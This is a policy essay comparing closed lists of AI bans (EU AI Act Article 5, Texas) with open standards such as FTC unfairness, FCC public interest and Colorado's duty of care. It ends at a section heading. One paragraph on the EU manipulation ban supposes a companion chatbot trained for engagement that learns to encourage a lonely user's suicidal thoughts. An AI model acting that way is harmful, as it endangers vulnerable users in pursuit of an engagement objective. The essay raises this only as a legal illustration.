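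Some governments were also slow to prepare. They had until 2 August 2025 to designate their authorities and a single point of contact, but in March 2026 the Commission's list included only eight of the 27 contact points, according to Marcelin's *Enforcement of the AI Act* (2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service. Denmark was further along, and its digital agency had finished its first inspections for banned practices, including some in telemarketing, by September 2026, according to Digitaliseringsstyrelsen's *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet* (2026).

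Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treated an event in October 2026 as the first test of enforcement. The event concerned incidents at AI laboratories, where the Act's separate rules for general-purpose models matter more than Article 5.

The record does not yet show whether the bans work, and it is unclear how much some of them add to existing law. In September 2024 the Dutch data protection authority fined Clearview AI more than €30 million under the GDPR, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. Clearview had built its facial recognition database by scraping photos from the internet, which point (e) now bans. The European Commission thinks that such scraping has no possible legal basis under EU data protection law. The practice was already illegal before point (e), which gives companies a clearer warning and raises the maximum fine.

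### Lists built on intent, and lists built on capability

The bans in the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since 1 January 2026, depend on what the developer or deployer intended. The Act forbids anyone to develop or deploy an AI system in a way that intentionally aims to encourage self-harm, violence or crime. It also forbids systems intended to discriminate unlawfully, though a discriminatory effect alone is not enough to prove intent. For systems that infringe constitutional rights, or that produce child sexual abuse images or illegal sexual deepfakes, the state has to show that this was the sole intent. The ban on social scoring applies only to government.

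Article 5(1)(a), the EU's ban on manipulation, applies where distorting people's behaviour is either the objective or the effect. The European Commission includes systems that learn manipulative techniques in training without anyone intending it, but would excuse incidental behaviour if the provider had taken proper precautions. Suppose a company trains a companion chatbot to keep people talking, and the chatbot learns to do so by encouraging a lonely user's suicidal thoughts. An EU authority could act if the ban's other conditions were met. Texas would have to prove that the company aimed to encourage suicidal thoughts, and the company probably didn't.

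"Sole intent" is even harder to meet. A general image generator that produces legal images as well as illegal ones has no sole purpose, so this part of the Texas list covers just those products built only to make illegal images.

The Texas approach gives companies very good notice of what is banned, since a company ought to know its own intentions. It may also stand up better to free-speech challenges. The penalties are much lighter than the EU's. Only the state attorney general can enforce the law, and must first give the company 60 days to fix the problem. Fines are $10,000 to $12,000 for a violation the company could have fixed and $80,000 to $200,000 for one it couldn't, with daily fines if the violation continues.

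The EU and Texas lists are both mostly about conduct, meaning what somebody does with an AI system, which is the usual choice. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, that host no developer of the most advanced models. It finds that prohibitions there address conduct nearly four times as often as capability, meaning what a system is able to do, and concludes that "enforcement waits on harm".

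That goes a little too far. The police enforce speed limits before anyone crashes, and most of Article 5 covers selling a system as well as using it. But Schwab and colleagues have a good point about general-purpose models. Their example is sexual imagery of children. The developer's choices about training data and safety tuning affect whether a model can generate it. People anywhere the model is available may then use it for that, so punishing them one at a time is a slow way to deal with the developer's decisions.

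A ban on a capability would apply to the developer before release. It would need a reliable test for the capability, and somebody would have to update the test as models changed. A legislature can't do that by itself, so a list of banned capabilities would probably need a technical regulator.

Only 22% of the provisions that Schwab and colleagues mapped are in binding law, so most are not enforceable. The figure covers prohibitions and other kinds of rule together.

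### The case for lists, premise by premise

The AI Now Institute defends bright-line bans mainly on democratic grounds. The fuller case for a closed list has four premises:

1. Elected lawmakers should decide which uses of AI are unacceptable.
2. Companies can read a list and know where they stand.
3. Because companies had notice, heavy fines are fair.
4. Officials who can't add to the list have less room for favouritism.

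The history of the emotion ban supports the first premise quite well. The European Parliament pushed for the ban and wanted it to cover police and border control too, but lost that part in negotiations with national governments. Voters can find out who wanted what, which they usually can't do when a regulator interprets "unfair".

The Commission, rather than lawmakers, decided whether the ban covers staff training, stadium guards or typing rhythm. It did so in guidelines on which no parliament votes. The Commission also has a large say in any change to Article 5, because that requires new legislation, which the Commission normally proposes in the EU.

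In 2025 the European Commission asked the public whether the list needed changes, and slightly more than 10% of the 547 respondents proposed new bans. Several wanted to ban emotion recognition in sensitive areas such as migration. The Commission saw no immediate need for this ban because it had no empirical evidence that treating these systems as high-risk was insufficient. Such evidence could hardly have existed, since the rules for high-risk systems had not started to apply. The Commission flagged the area for further consideration.

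The scraping ban gives companies much clearer notice than the manipulation ban, with its test of "significant harm". Even the emotion ban is confusing at the edges, partly because the European Commission wants the prohibitions in general read narrowly, since the fines are so high, but wants "emotions" and "workplace" read broadly and the exceptions read narrowly. A company with a borderline product could find support in this guidance for calling it either banned or allowed.

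The draft guidelines also came out late, after the bans had taken effect, and would apply only once formally adopted. The European Commission called clarity "essential" for companies when it approved the draft.

These are real defects, but a public-interest standard would give most employers less guidance. An employer instructed to use AI in the public interest could not tell from that alone whether it may use AI to infer employees' emotions from their faces. Under Article 5, most employers can rule this out in a minute, without considering hard cases such as the stadium guards. The list gives good notice to the large majority whose plans are not borderline, and Kaplow's point about the cost of legal advice suggests that most of the list's benefit comes from this.

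The third premise is the weakest. If a fine of 7% of turnover is fair only when the company had clear notice, the limit should be lower for the vaguer ban on manipulation than for the ban on scraping, but both bans in Article 5 carry the same limit. European law also allows heavy fines without a precise list. Clearview, for example, was fined under the GDPR, whose terms are much more general.

High fines can also weaken a ban. The European Commission cites the size of the fines as a reason to interpret the prohibitions narrowly, so a higher penalty may mean that fewer cases count as violations. A legislature that wanted to reach more conduct might do better with a lower maximum fine, or with an order to stop for a first violation and a heavy fine for a second. Texas's 60-day cure period works similarly, but without the heavy fine.

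A closed list does deny officials one dangerous power, the power to declare a company's harmless product unlawful because the company criticised the government. Unless the product fits one of the items, the company can point to the list in its defence.

Officials still choose whom to investigate, which matters a great deal when they have few staff and employers in 27 countries to cover. A list full of words like "disproportionate" also lets them treat a friend's product more leniently than an enemy's. The fourth premise is strongest for a short list of precise bans and weakens as the items become more like standards.

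### Getting around a list

Companies can also restructure their products so that a ban no longer applies. Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, study what they call "avoision", behaviour that complies with the letter of the AI Act while defeating its purpose. They sort it into three kinds and give a precedent for each:

- A company can move its activity outside the law's scope. When the EU began to regulate genetically modified crops, seed producers used radiation and chemicals to get plants with similar qualities that didn't legally count as genetically modified.
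- It can fit itself into an exemption. Japan killed about 330 whales a year under an exemption for scientific research.
- It can move into a category with lighter rules. Chrysler designed a small car so that US environmental rules would treat it as a light truck.

Yew and colleagues include only strategies that would save a company money. They cite an estimate that complying with the Act costs up to €400,000 for some systems, a figure mostly relevant to high-risk ones. A company whose product is on the banned list stands to lose the whole EU market for it, so it should have a stronger incentive to look for a way around the ban.

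Their taxonomy is a set of hypotheses, since the Act was too new for much avoidance to have been documented, but at least one of the strategies has already come up in Europe. They expect some companies to add a person to the process so that the system looks less autonomous. At Budapest Bank, employees made the final choice about whom to call back, but the Hungarian authority still decided that the process was automated.

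Article 5 has some protection against this. Releasing a banned system under an open-source licence doesn't exempt it, and the research exemption doesn't cover selling the system or testing it in real-world conditions. The European Commission also interprets the bans so that a vendor can't avoid them by relabelling an emotion as an attitude, and a police force can't avoid them by adding a trivial fact to a profile and claiming that the prediction no longer rests "solely" on profiling.

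Each of these readings also makes the law somewhat less clear. Whether an extra fact is "meaningful" is a matter of judgment, so even police forces that want to obey the law have to guess what counts.

Under AI Now's approach of banning emotion detection everywhere, nobody could avoid the ban by pointing the camera at customers or by claiming that an app isn't really part of a school's teaching. Vendors could still argue that their products detect fatigue, not emotion. Without exceptions, the ban would also cover tools that help people with autism or improve accessibility for blind and deaf people, which the European Commission treats as legitimate medical uses. If lawmakers add an exception for those tools, some vendors will describe their products as accessibility aids.

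## Open standards and how regulators fill them

In 1914 the US Congress passed two laws against monopoly nineteen days apart, one built on a list and the other on an open standard. The Clayton Act named practices that had helped companies become monopolies over the previous twenty years, such as buying shares in a competitor or tying customers to a single supplier. The Federal Trade Commission Act, which came first, created the FTC and told it to stop "unfair methods of competition" without defining them.

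### Why Congress refused to write a list

The omission was deliberate. The House members who negotiated the final text explained why in a report quoted in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Federal Trade Commission v. R. F. Keppel & Bro., Inc.* (1934). They saw "no limit to human inventiveness in this field", so even if Congress banned every unfair practice it knew of, it would immediately have to start again. They also thought no definition could fit every kind of business in every part of the country, because a practice that is harmful in some circumstances can be useful in others.

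Both points favour a standard over a rule on cost, though the second is weak where hundreds of employers buy the same call-centre software.

The Senate committee had reached the same view with help from the Illinois Manufacturers' Association, whose representative pointed out that once Congress had written twenty unfair practices into the law, "it would be quite possible to invent others".

Section 7 of the Clayton Act, for example, restricted buying a competitor's shares, so companies bought the competitor's factories and other assets instead. In 1934 the Supreme Court held that a company that had bought the shares illegally could escape the FTC by taking over the assets and then disposing of the shares, even after the FTC had begun proceedings. FTC commissioner Freer (1938) called the section "almost a nullity" in a speech, *The Federal Trade Commission and the Consumer*. Congress did not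 extend Section 7 to asset purchases until 1950.

The open standard also started badly. The FTC had ordered some merchants to stop requiring customers who bought steel ties for cotton bales to buy bagging as well. In *Federal Trade Commission v. Gratz* (1920), a majority of the U.S. Supreme Court rejected the order. It held that courts, not the FTC, ultimately decide what "unfair" means, and that the word did not cover practices that nobody had previously regarded as immoral or as a danger to competition. That reading left the FTC with roughly the power that a list of banned practices would have given it.

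Then the FTC tried to stop a company from claiming that people could safely take its thyroid product to lose weight without seeing a doctor. In 1931 the Court refused to enforce the order because the FTC had not shown any harm to competitors. According to Freer, the agency spent much of its time and money proving such harm even where the injury to consumers was plain. Congress fixed this in 1938 by adding a ban on "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". Both laws therefore needed an amendment after the courts read them narrowly, which took Congress seven years for the open standard and sixteen for the list. This favours the open standard, though two cases don't prove much.

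By 1934 the Court had become more generous to the FTC. R. F. Keppel sold penny candy in boxes that worked as lotteries, such as one of 120 pieces in which four had a cent hidden in the wrapper. Shops near schools sold much of this candy to children, and some competitors lost trade because they thought it wrong to encourage children to gamble and refused to copy the scheme. The scheme deceived nobody, and any competitor was free to copy it, so it fell outside every type of unfairness the Court had recognised. The Court nevertheless held it unfair and wrote that the FTC must consider new practices "as they arise".

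The FTC Act lets the agency bring a case only if doing so would be "to the interest of the public". The Court thought the candy case qualified because at least forty manufacturers used the method. This public-interest requirement keeps the FTC out of private disputes, but it doesn't make any conduct illegal.

### From "unfair" to a three-part test

The FTC first clarified what "unfair" meant through orders against single companies and conferences with whole industries. Under the 1938 rules for macaroni, for example, a manufacturer could not use yellow colouring or a yellow wrapper to suggest more eggs than the noodles contained. Nobody could have deduced this rule from the statute, and Congress was unlikely to legislate on something so minor.

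By 1964 the FTC had decided enough cases to name three factors for judging whether a practice is unfair, according to its later policy statement (FTC, 1980). The factors were whether the practice injures consumers, whether it offends established public policy, and whether it is unethical or unscrupulous. In *FTC v. Sperry & Hutchinson Co* (1972), a case about trading stamps, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against the agency but quoted the three factors with apparent approval. The D.C. Circuit then confirmed in *National Petroleum Refiners Association v. FTC* (1973) that the agency could write general rules as well as decide single cases.

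The FTC's later use of its unfairness power is the best-known warning about open standards in American consumer law. According to Howard Beales, a former director of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, the agency came to treat any one of the three factors as enough to make a practice unfair. It proposed banning all advertising aimed at children as immoral, and limiting advertisements for non-prescription medicines to the exact terms on the official label, without asking whether any other wording had hurt anyone. Its chair thought that "unfair" might cover tax cheats, polluters and the employment of illegal immigrants. Congress let the agency's funding lapse for several days, stopped it from using unfairness in new rules to restrict advertising, and did not reauthorise it for fourteen years.

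Beales describes this as overreach followed by correction. But several of the proposals were popular, and much of the campaign against them came from businesses that stood to lose money. Whoever was right, the episode shows that a regulator that uses an open standard ambitiously can lose much of its power.

The 1980 policy statement, which all five commissioners signed, was the agency's attempt to reassure Congress. From then on a practice would be unfair mainly if it caused consumers an injury that met three tests:

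1. The injury is substantial. A small loss to many people can qualify, but offended taste and emotional distress ordinarily do not.
2. Benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it.
3. Consumers could not reasonably have avoided it.

In one of the agency's examples, a company's servicemen took a home furnace apart and refused to put it back together until the owner agreed to buy something. The commissioners decided that public policy would serve mostly as evidence of injury, and they dropped the "unethical" factor, which they said they had never relied on alone.

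The test proved workable in 1986, when the FTC applied it to Orkin, a pest control company that had promised customers lifetime termite protection for a fixed annual fee and then raised the fee on 207,000 contracts. Beales notes that each customer lost only about seven dollars a year, but Orkin took in more than $7.5 million. The company had not deceived anyone when it signed the contracts, so the FTC needed its unfairness authority to bring the case. In 1994 Congress wrote the test into the statute. Under section 45(n) of title 15 of the U.S. Code (2018), the FTC has "no authority" to call a practice unfair unless the practice meets all three parts of the test, and public policy may not be the "primary basis" for the decision.

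This made the law much clearer, but it also put many of the harms that worry people about AI outside the law's reach. If an American bank used software to rank its callers by anger, as Budapest Bank did, it would be hard to say what the substantial injury was. A customer who sounded furious might even have gained by being called back sooner. Much of Article 5 of the EU's AI Act protects dignity and equal treatment, whether or not anyone loses money or is physically hurt, and the FTC's test fits those aims poorly.

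### Broadcasting "as public convenience, interest, or necessity requires"

Congress set an even more open standard for radio and has never added a definition like the one for unfairness. The Radio Act of 1927 created the Federal Radio Commission, which granted and renewed licences when doing so served the "public interest, convenience, or necessity". The Communications Act of 1934 passed the same standard on to the FCC.

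The phrase came from the law of railways and utilities. Henry Friendly, a federal appeals judge, argued in 1962 that it had meant something there, because the question was whether the public needed another railway line. In radio, several applicants often wanted the same frequency, and Friendly thought the phrase gave the regulator almost no guidance on choosing among them.

The radio regulator gave the public-interest standard its meaning case by case. In 1930 it refused to renew the licence of KFKB, a Kansas station owned by John Brinkley, a doctor famous for implanting goat glands in men. Brinkley read listeners' letters about their ailments on the air and prescribed medicines for people he had never examined. The Radio Act did not mention medical advice, but an appeals court upheld the decision the next year. Soon afterwards the regulator also took a Los Angeles station off the air because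 its minister had used it to attack Catholics, Jews and local officials, and the court upheld that too. A closed list guards better against this kind of abuse by regulators, but it would have stopped Brinkley only if its drafters had anticipated prescribing on the air.

The largest early use of the standard was to regulate networks. By the end of 1938, 341 of the country's 660 commercial stations belonged to national networks, and these stations had more than 97% of night-time broadcasting power. In 1941 the FCC adopted rules against licensing stations whose network contracts restricted them, for example by forbidding them to carry another network's programmes. The rules also stopped one company from running two networks at once, as the National Broadcasting Company was doing.

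NBC sued, arguing that Congress had asked the FCC to prevent interference between stations, not to reorganise the industry. The Supreme Court rejected this argument 5–2 in *National Broadcasting Co. v. United States* (1943). Justice Felix Frankfurter wrote that the FCC had to decide who would make up the radio traffic as well as police it. The Act provided for special regulations for network stations but did not specify what their contracts could contain. NBC sold one of its networks, which became ABC.

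Frankfurter also rejected the complaint that "public interest" was too vague. He thought the rest of the Act gave the phrase its meaning, because it showed that Congress cared about the listening public and about making good use of a limited number of frequencies.

In 1959 the economist Ronald Coase attacked both parts of this reasoning in his article *The Federal Communications Commission*. He wrote that the phrase "lacks any definite meaning" and that the FCC's inconsistent decisions had kept it from acquiring one. He also thought that scarcity did not explain why the government should assign frequencies, since land is scarce too and governments usually let buyers compete for it by price. Coase wanted the government to sell rights to use frequencies and leave the rest to the market and ordinary law. When he proposed this to the FCC, a commissioner asked whether it was all a big joke. The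 FCC held its first licence auction in 1994.

Frankfurter had already given one reply to Coase's criticism in a 1940 case, where he wrote that the standard was as concrete as such a complicated field allowed. That explains why Congress chose the phrase, but it doesn't help a company that wants to know what the phrase requires. Another reply is that the FCC wrote quite precise rules under the standard, on network contracts and later on newspaper ownership. Coase's criticism is therefore more convincing for the FCC's choices between rival applicants than for its rules of conduct.

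The third reply matters most for AI. An auction can decide who should have a frequency because it shows which bidder values it most. It can't show whether a use is harmful, and a company that profits from manipulating people might bid a lot. An AI regulator would have to judge whether a use is harmful, which Coase's solution avoids.

Licensing also changes who has to make the case. A broadcast station in the United States needs a licence to operate, so an applicant has to persuade the FCC that the public interest supports its plans. Under the FTC Act, a company needs no advance permission, and the agency has to show that a practice is unfair. A public-interest test for AI would therefore work quite differently depending on whether developers needed permission first.

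### The FTC and AI

The FTC's case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid applied the 1938 wording to facial recognition. The FTC said the company used the technology in hundreds of stores from 2012 to 2020 to identify people it believed had previously shoplifted or caused trouble. The company built its database from tens of thousands of pictures, many of them low-quality images from security cameras, employees' phones and news stories.

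The system produced thousands of false matches. It matched customers with people Rite Aid had added to the database because of incidents thousands of miles away, and it flagged one person at dozens of stores across the country. Employees followed customers, searched them, ordered them to leave or called the police, sometimes in front of friends and family. False alerts were more likely in stores in mostly Black and Asian neighbourhoods. Rite Aid had not told customers about the system or asked its suppliers whether anyone had tested its accuracy.

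These facts fit the three-part test well. Public searches and police calls are more than hurt feelings, customers can't avoid a system they don't know about, and catching shoplifters doesn't require unreliable photographs or untrained staff. The EU's list probably would not have covered the practice, because Article 5 restricts live facial recognition only for law enforcement, and Rite Aid built its database mostly from its own pictures. European privacy law and the AI Act's high-risk rules might have applied.

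The FTC's *In the Matter of Rite Aid Corporation* records that the agency announced the settlement in December 2023 and that a federal judge entered the order on 26 February 2024. The order bars Rite Aid from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years. The company also had to delete the images and any algorithms built from them, and tell other companies holding either to do the same. If it later uses other biometric systems to track customers, it must notify the people it enrols, investigate their complaints in writing and stop if it cannot control the risks. Inside Privacy's *Rite Aid Settles FTC Allegations Regarding Use of Facial Recognition Technology* describes the monitoring programme the company would need before resuming some uses after the ban.

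The FTC's order against Rite Aid sets detailed rules for facial recognition in shops, but it binds only that company, which closed its last stores in 2025. Other retailers can read the order as a guide to what the FTC considers careful use, but they can't rely on it as a precedent as they could a court's judgment, because the parties settled. The order also came late, more than eleven years after Rite Aid started using the system.

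The penalties partly make up for the lack of warning. A first unfair practice generally leads to an order to stop, without a fine. The FTC can seek civil penalties if the company breaks the order, or if it knowingly breaks a rule the agency has issued. In his dissent in *Gratz*, Justice Louis Brandeis described an FTC order standing alone as "only informative and advisory". Congress has since made the orders much tougher, but it has kept the idea that heavy penalties should usually follow a specific warning. By contrast, a European company that breaks one of the vaguer items in Article 5 can be fined for its first offence.

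Since 2025 the FTC has mostly pursued companies that misdescribe their AI products. Workado, for example, claimed that its tool could detect AI-written text with 98% accuracy, but testing found 53% accuracy on general text. The FTC ordered the company to stop making such claims without evidence. The case rests on ordinary deception law, the more settled half of the 1938 phrase "unfair or deceptive". Beales explains that the agency doesn't have to weigh benefits in a deception case because false claims rarely have any.

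In September 2025 the FTC also ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character Technologies, to hand over information about how their companion chatbots affect children. The orders were for a study and did not accuse the companies of wrongdoing. An advantage of the FTC's open mandate is that it could issue them without Congress first passing a chatbot law.

The FTC has also reversed itself. In 2024 it acted against Rytr, whose writing assistant could produce detailed customer reviews with little input from the user, and barred the company from offering a review-writing service. Two of the five commissioners dissented. In December 2025, under new leadership but with the three-part test unchanged, the FTC set the order aside, saying that the complaint had not met the statute's requirements and that the order burdened AI innovation.

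### Colorado's duty of reasonable care

Colorado tried an open standard written specifically for AI. Its 2024 law covered AI systems that made, or were a substantial factor in making, important decisions in areas such as jobs, loans, housing and health care. According to Alston & Bird, developers and the companies using their systems had to take "reasonable care" to protect people from algorithmic discrimination.

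Courts have long used the standard of reasonable care to decide accident cases, asking what a careful person would have done. In 2024 there was no settled practice for AI against which to judge a company, so the legislature specified some. Companies had to run risk-management programmes, carry out impact assessments and make disclosures, and the law presumed that a company which met its requirements had taken reasonable care. The presumption gave companies definite steps to follow, but it risked rewarding good paperwork over good results.

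Nobody found out how this would work. Governor Jared Polis had signed the bill despite "reservations" (EPIC, *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, 2026), and attempts to amend it failed in 2025. That August, the legislature postponed the law's start from February to June 2026. Elon Musk's AI company xAI challenged the law in federal court, and on 27 April 2026 the court temporarily blocked enforcement (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026). The state attorney general said he would not enforce the law that summer anyway (Lowenstein Sandler, *Colorado's AI Landscape*).

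On 14 May 2026 Polis signed a replacement for the Colorado AI Act. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless xAI's lawsuit delays it, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) explains. The new law replaces the duty of care and impact assessments with requirements for transparency, record-keeping and certain consumer rights when an automated tool "materially influences" an important decision. Only the attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*.

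The best-known American attempt at a general duty of care for AI was repealed before anyone brought a case under it, and neither its critics nor its supporters can cite an example of it harming a business or protecting anyone. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reported in July, two months after the repeal, that a federal proposal aimed at state AI laws specifically mentioned the repealed law.

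The replacement law still needs interpretation, since somebody has to say when a tool "materially influences" a decision. The attorney general must now write rules, which was optional under the 2024 law, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*. He published an interim draft on 6 October 2026 and told companies that he would focus first on "egregious and intentional violations".

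The US Chamber of Commerce's *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026) objected that the promise does not bind future enforcement and that the attorney general had not defined or illustrated those words. The Chamber asked him to delay the rules for a year after publishing the final version, or at least to put the policy into the rules and give companies a chance to correct mistakes. It is understandable that the Chamber wanted him to turn the standard into a rule, but he would have to do so without having seen any cases.

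### Proposals for a public-interest regulator

Some legislators want to apply the broadcasting approach to digital platforms and AI. In 2022 Senator Michael Bennet of Colorado introduced the Digital Platform Commission Act, which would have created a five-member federal commission to regulate platforms "consistent with the public interest, convenience, and necessity". When he reintroduced it in 2023, he widened its definition of a platform to include services offering content "primarily generated by algorithmic processes", so that it would cover companies such as OpenAI. Neither version became law.

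Bennet's bill borrowed the phrase and added a list of aims, such as competition, consumer protection, and fair and safe algorithms. It would have let the new commission pick out "systemically important" platforms for stricter rules and set up a council of experts and industry representatives to propose codes of conduct. The aims help because a court could at least ask whether a rule served one of them. But they give no guidance for when two of them conflict, for instance when a safety requirement is so expensive that only the largest companies can meet it. The commission would have had to make that choice, which is probably the most important one in AI policy.

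An earlier proposal relied on more familiar duties. In 2020 Tom Wheeler, who had chaired the FCC, and two other former officials, Phil Verveer and Gene Kimmelman, called for a Digital Platform Agency that would enforce a duty of care and a duty to deal with competitors, and would work out codes with the industry. A duty of care requires a company to take sensible precautions, which is narrower than requiring its product to serve the public interest. A harmless but pointless app would satisfy a duty of care but might fail a public-interest standard.

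In 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the most capable models. Later that year Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework for an independent body to license advanced models and risky uses, with requirements such as testing before release and reporting of incidents. If Congress combined licensing with Bennet's wording, the regulator could refuse to license a model because it was not convinced that the public needed it. This would be the strongest version of a public-interest mandate and the one most open to abuse, as the case of the radio minister in Los Angeles illustrates.

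A regulator with the broad mandate these proposals describe could have dealt with companion chatbots, fake reviews and facial recognition in shops as each appeared. But the FTC has already handled all three to some degree, so the case for a new regulator depends on the harms that section 45(n) excludes, especially those that are not financial or physical and those that no single consumer suffers. The FTC's experience also gives the least guidance on how to regulate these harms.

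### Whether experience makes a standard predictable

Defenders of open standards concede that companies learn little at first from terms like "unfair" or "public interest," but they expect the meaning to become clear as decisions accumulate. The Senate committee was counting on this in 1914 when it compared "unfair competition" with the "reasonable rate" of railway law.

The ban on unfair acts and practices partly supports them. Lawyers can now organise their advice around three definite questions, which the FTC has asked for more than four decades. But cases alone did not produce this test. After fifty years of cases, the FTC had the three factors of 1964, which were so loose that it could use them to propose banning children's advertising. The useful test came out of a fight with Congress, and it owes much of its stability to the 1994 statute, which stops a new majority of commissioners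 from dropping it. This history is closer to a legislature writing a rule late, with better information, than to a standard becoming clear by itself.

The meaning of "unfair methods of competition," which appears beside "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in the FTC Act, is still unsettled after 112 years. The FTC has applied it longer than the other phrase, and Congress has never defined it. In its 2015 *Statement of Enforcement Principles Regarding "Unfair Methods of Competition"*, the FTC said it would interpret the phrase much as courts interpret the main antitrust law. Khan argued in *FTC Chair Khan on the Enforcement Policy Regarding Unfair Methods of Competition* that this left the phrase covering almost nothing that antitrust law did not already cover. The FTC withdrew the statement in 2021, while she was chair, and issued a much broader one the next year.

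Scholars with different sympathies have reached similar conclusions about unfairness under Section 5. Werden (2023), in *Unfair Methods of Competition under Section 5*, finds that the principle Congress thought it had laid down never took definite form. The GW Competition & Innovation Lab's *Draft for an FTC Policy Statement* (2024) says that both unfairness provisions have "long resisted" a more precise definition, and that this has caused trouble for enforcers as well as businesses. That criticism is fair for unfair methods of competition but too harsh for unfair acts and practices, given the three-part test.

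As Coase's complaint about broadcasting suggests, decisions make a standard clearer only if later ones follow earlier ones. A regulator is freer than a court to depart from its earlier decisions, as the FCC did over newspaper ownership. Kaplow's idea that a precedent can turn a standard into a rule applies best when courts make the decisions or Congress settles the result.

A regulator also needs cases to give an open standard meaning, and the FTC has often had few. Beales reports that it rarely used its unfairness authority between 1964 and 1972, and avoided it almost entirely for much of the 1990s, even stretching deception to cover conduct that was only unfair. The FTC has brought few AI cases, most of them ended in settlements, and the Rytr order lasted about a year. So a company that wants to know whether its AI product is unfair will learn more from the FTC's written guidance, and from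 who currently runs the agency, than from its past decisions.

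## How each design fares in court

Many American lawyers doubt that a regulator could use a public-interest mandate for AI even if Congress granted one. Since 2022 the Supreme Court has cut back the power of federal agencies in several ways, and its rulings seem to favour a statute that names the banned uses. Set out step by step, the argument is:

1. Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and an instruction to regulate AI in the public interest doesn't contain one.
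2. Courts no longer accept an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute, so a regulator that relies on open words will lose.
3. Courts demand clear authorization for decisions of great economic or political significance, and general words can't provide it.
4. A list of banned uses avoids all of this, because Congress has already made the decisions.

On this view, Congress should write a list if it wants its AI law to survive.

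### Whether "the public interest" is guidance enough

The US Constitution gives all federal legislative power to Congress, and the nondelegation doctrine stops Congress from passing that power on, though it may let an agency use judgment in carrying out a law. Since 1928 the Supreme Court has tested such statutes by asking whether they contain an intelligible principle. A court looks for the policy the agency must pursue, the limits on its power, and a standard definite enough for judges and the public to tell whether the agency has followed it. The more power Congress grants, the more guidance it must give. It can let an agency define a country grain elevator with almost no guidance, but it must give substantial guidance on rules that affect the whole economy.

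Only two provisions have ever failed this test, both in 1935. One let the president ban shipments of petroleum products but gave no criteria for when or why he should. The other let him approve "codes of fair competition" for any industry in the country, with little guidance beyond the general goal of reviving the economy.

In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), a non-profit group challenged part of a 1996 law before the U.S. Supreme Court. The law told the FCC to collect from phone companies whatever was "sufficient" to subsidise communications services for people and institutions that the market served badly. In early 2022 the charge was 25.2% of the companies' revenue from interstate and international calls, and the group asked the FCC to set it at zero. The group argued that "sufficient" set a minimum but no maximum, so the FCC could take as much as it liked.

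Six justices disagreed. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that an amount well above what a purpose requires is excessive, not sufficient. For example, a friend asked to order sufficient food for five people hasn't followed the instructions if he orders 500 pizzas.

The rest of the statute set out what the money has to be sufficient for. It named the people and places to help, such as rural areas, low-income households, schools and libraries. The Court also read it as limiting the subsidies to services that are affordable, that most households already buy, and that are essential to education, health or safety. These conditions would have stopped the FCC from paying for whatever it thought worthwhile.

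The statute also lets the FCC add principles where the "public interest, convenience, and necessity" calls for them. The group read this as letting the agency rewrite its own powers. The Court pointed out that any new principle must also be consistent with the rest of the Act, so the FCC can use the clause only to narrow its discretion. It added that "public interest" in a regulatory statute takes its meaning from that statute's purposes, not from the general welfare, much as Justice Frankfurter had said about radio in 1943.

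A one-line law telling a commission to regulate AI in the public interest would be at serious risk of being struck down, because courts would have no other provisions to use in interpreting "the public interest." Nobody is seriously proposing such a law. Senator Bennet's platform bill at least listed aims, and a drafter could reduce the risk further by specifying whom the regulator must protect, from what kinds of harm, and what it must find before it bans anything.

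The ruling also eases a worry specific to technology. The 1996 Act describes universal service as an "evolving level" of services, which the challengers thought let the FCC redefine its job at will. The Court replied that if Congress had promised a landline in every home, the programme would have become obsolete long ago. It did not object to a standard that changes with technology, as long as the conditions around it stay fixed.

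Justice Neil Gorsuch, joined by two colleagues, dissented. The dissent was mainly about tax, since Gorsuch regarded the charge as one and thought Congress had to set the rate or at least a cap, but it also contains the best argument against a public-interest standard for AI. Gorsuch accepted that "public interest" has some content in broadcasting, where the government has to share out a limited set of publicly owned frequencies, but the same words may mean nothing elsewhere. In 1974 the Court found that they gave the FCC too little guidance for raising revenue, and in an older case it warned against assuming that familiar terms can guide an agency in "uncharted fields". AI is largely uncharted, and it has no equivalent of the limited frequencies that Frankfurter relied on. An AI bill that copied the broadcasting phrase would therefore lack the history that gives the phrase its meaning.

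Two other provisions let the FCC fund "additional" and "advanced" services for schools, libraries and health care providers without applying the usual conditions. The majority declined to rule on them because the challengers hadn't attacked them separately. Gorsuch took this as a sign that even the majority would not defend every delegation, and that seems a fair reading.

Under Bennet's bill, a council that included industry representatives would have proposed codes of conduct, and a company might object that its competitors were writing its rules. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let some coal producers set wages and hours for the rest. Four years later it approved a scheme in which coal companies proposed prices and an agency could accept, change or reject them. In 2025 the Court applied the same distinction to uphold the role of the private company that helps run the phone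 fund, even though the FCC rarely changed the company's figures. An AI commission could probably adopt industry codes constitutionally so long as it formally made the final decision, though in practice it might still approve whatever the industry sent it.

So the claim that a public-interest mandate is unconstitutional is weak for any statute of normal length. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who joined the majority, reasoned that the Court can be lenient because other doctrines now do much to keep agencies within their limits. He was more concerned about agencies whose heads the president can't freely dismiss, a restriction at issue in *Trump v. Slaughter*.

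These rules apply to Congress, but states have their own constitutions, and some state courts are stricter. In 2020 the Michigan Supreme Court struck down a 1945 law under which the governor had issued pandemic orders, because the words "reasonable" and "necessary" did not limit her enough. A state that sets up an AI regulator needs to check its own precedents.

### Who decides what open words mean

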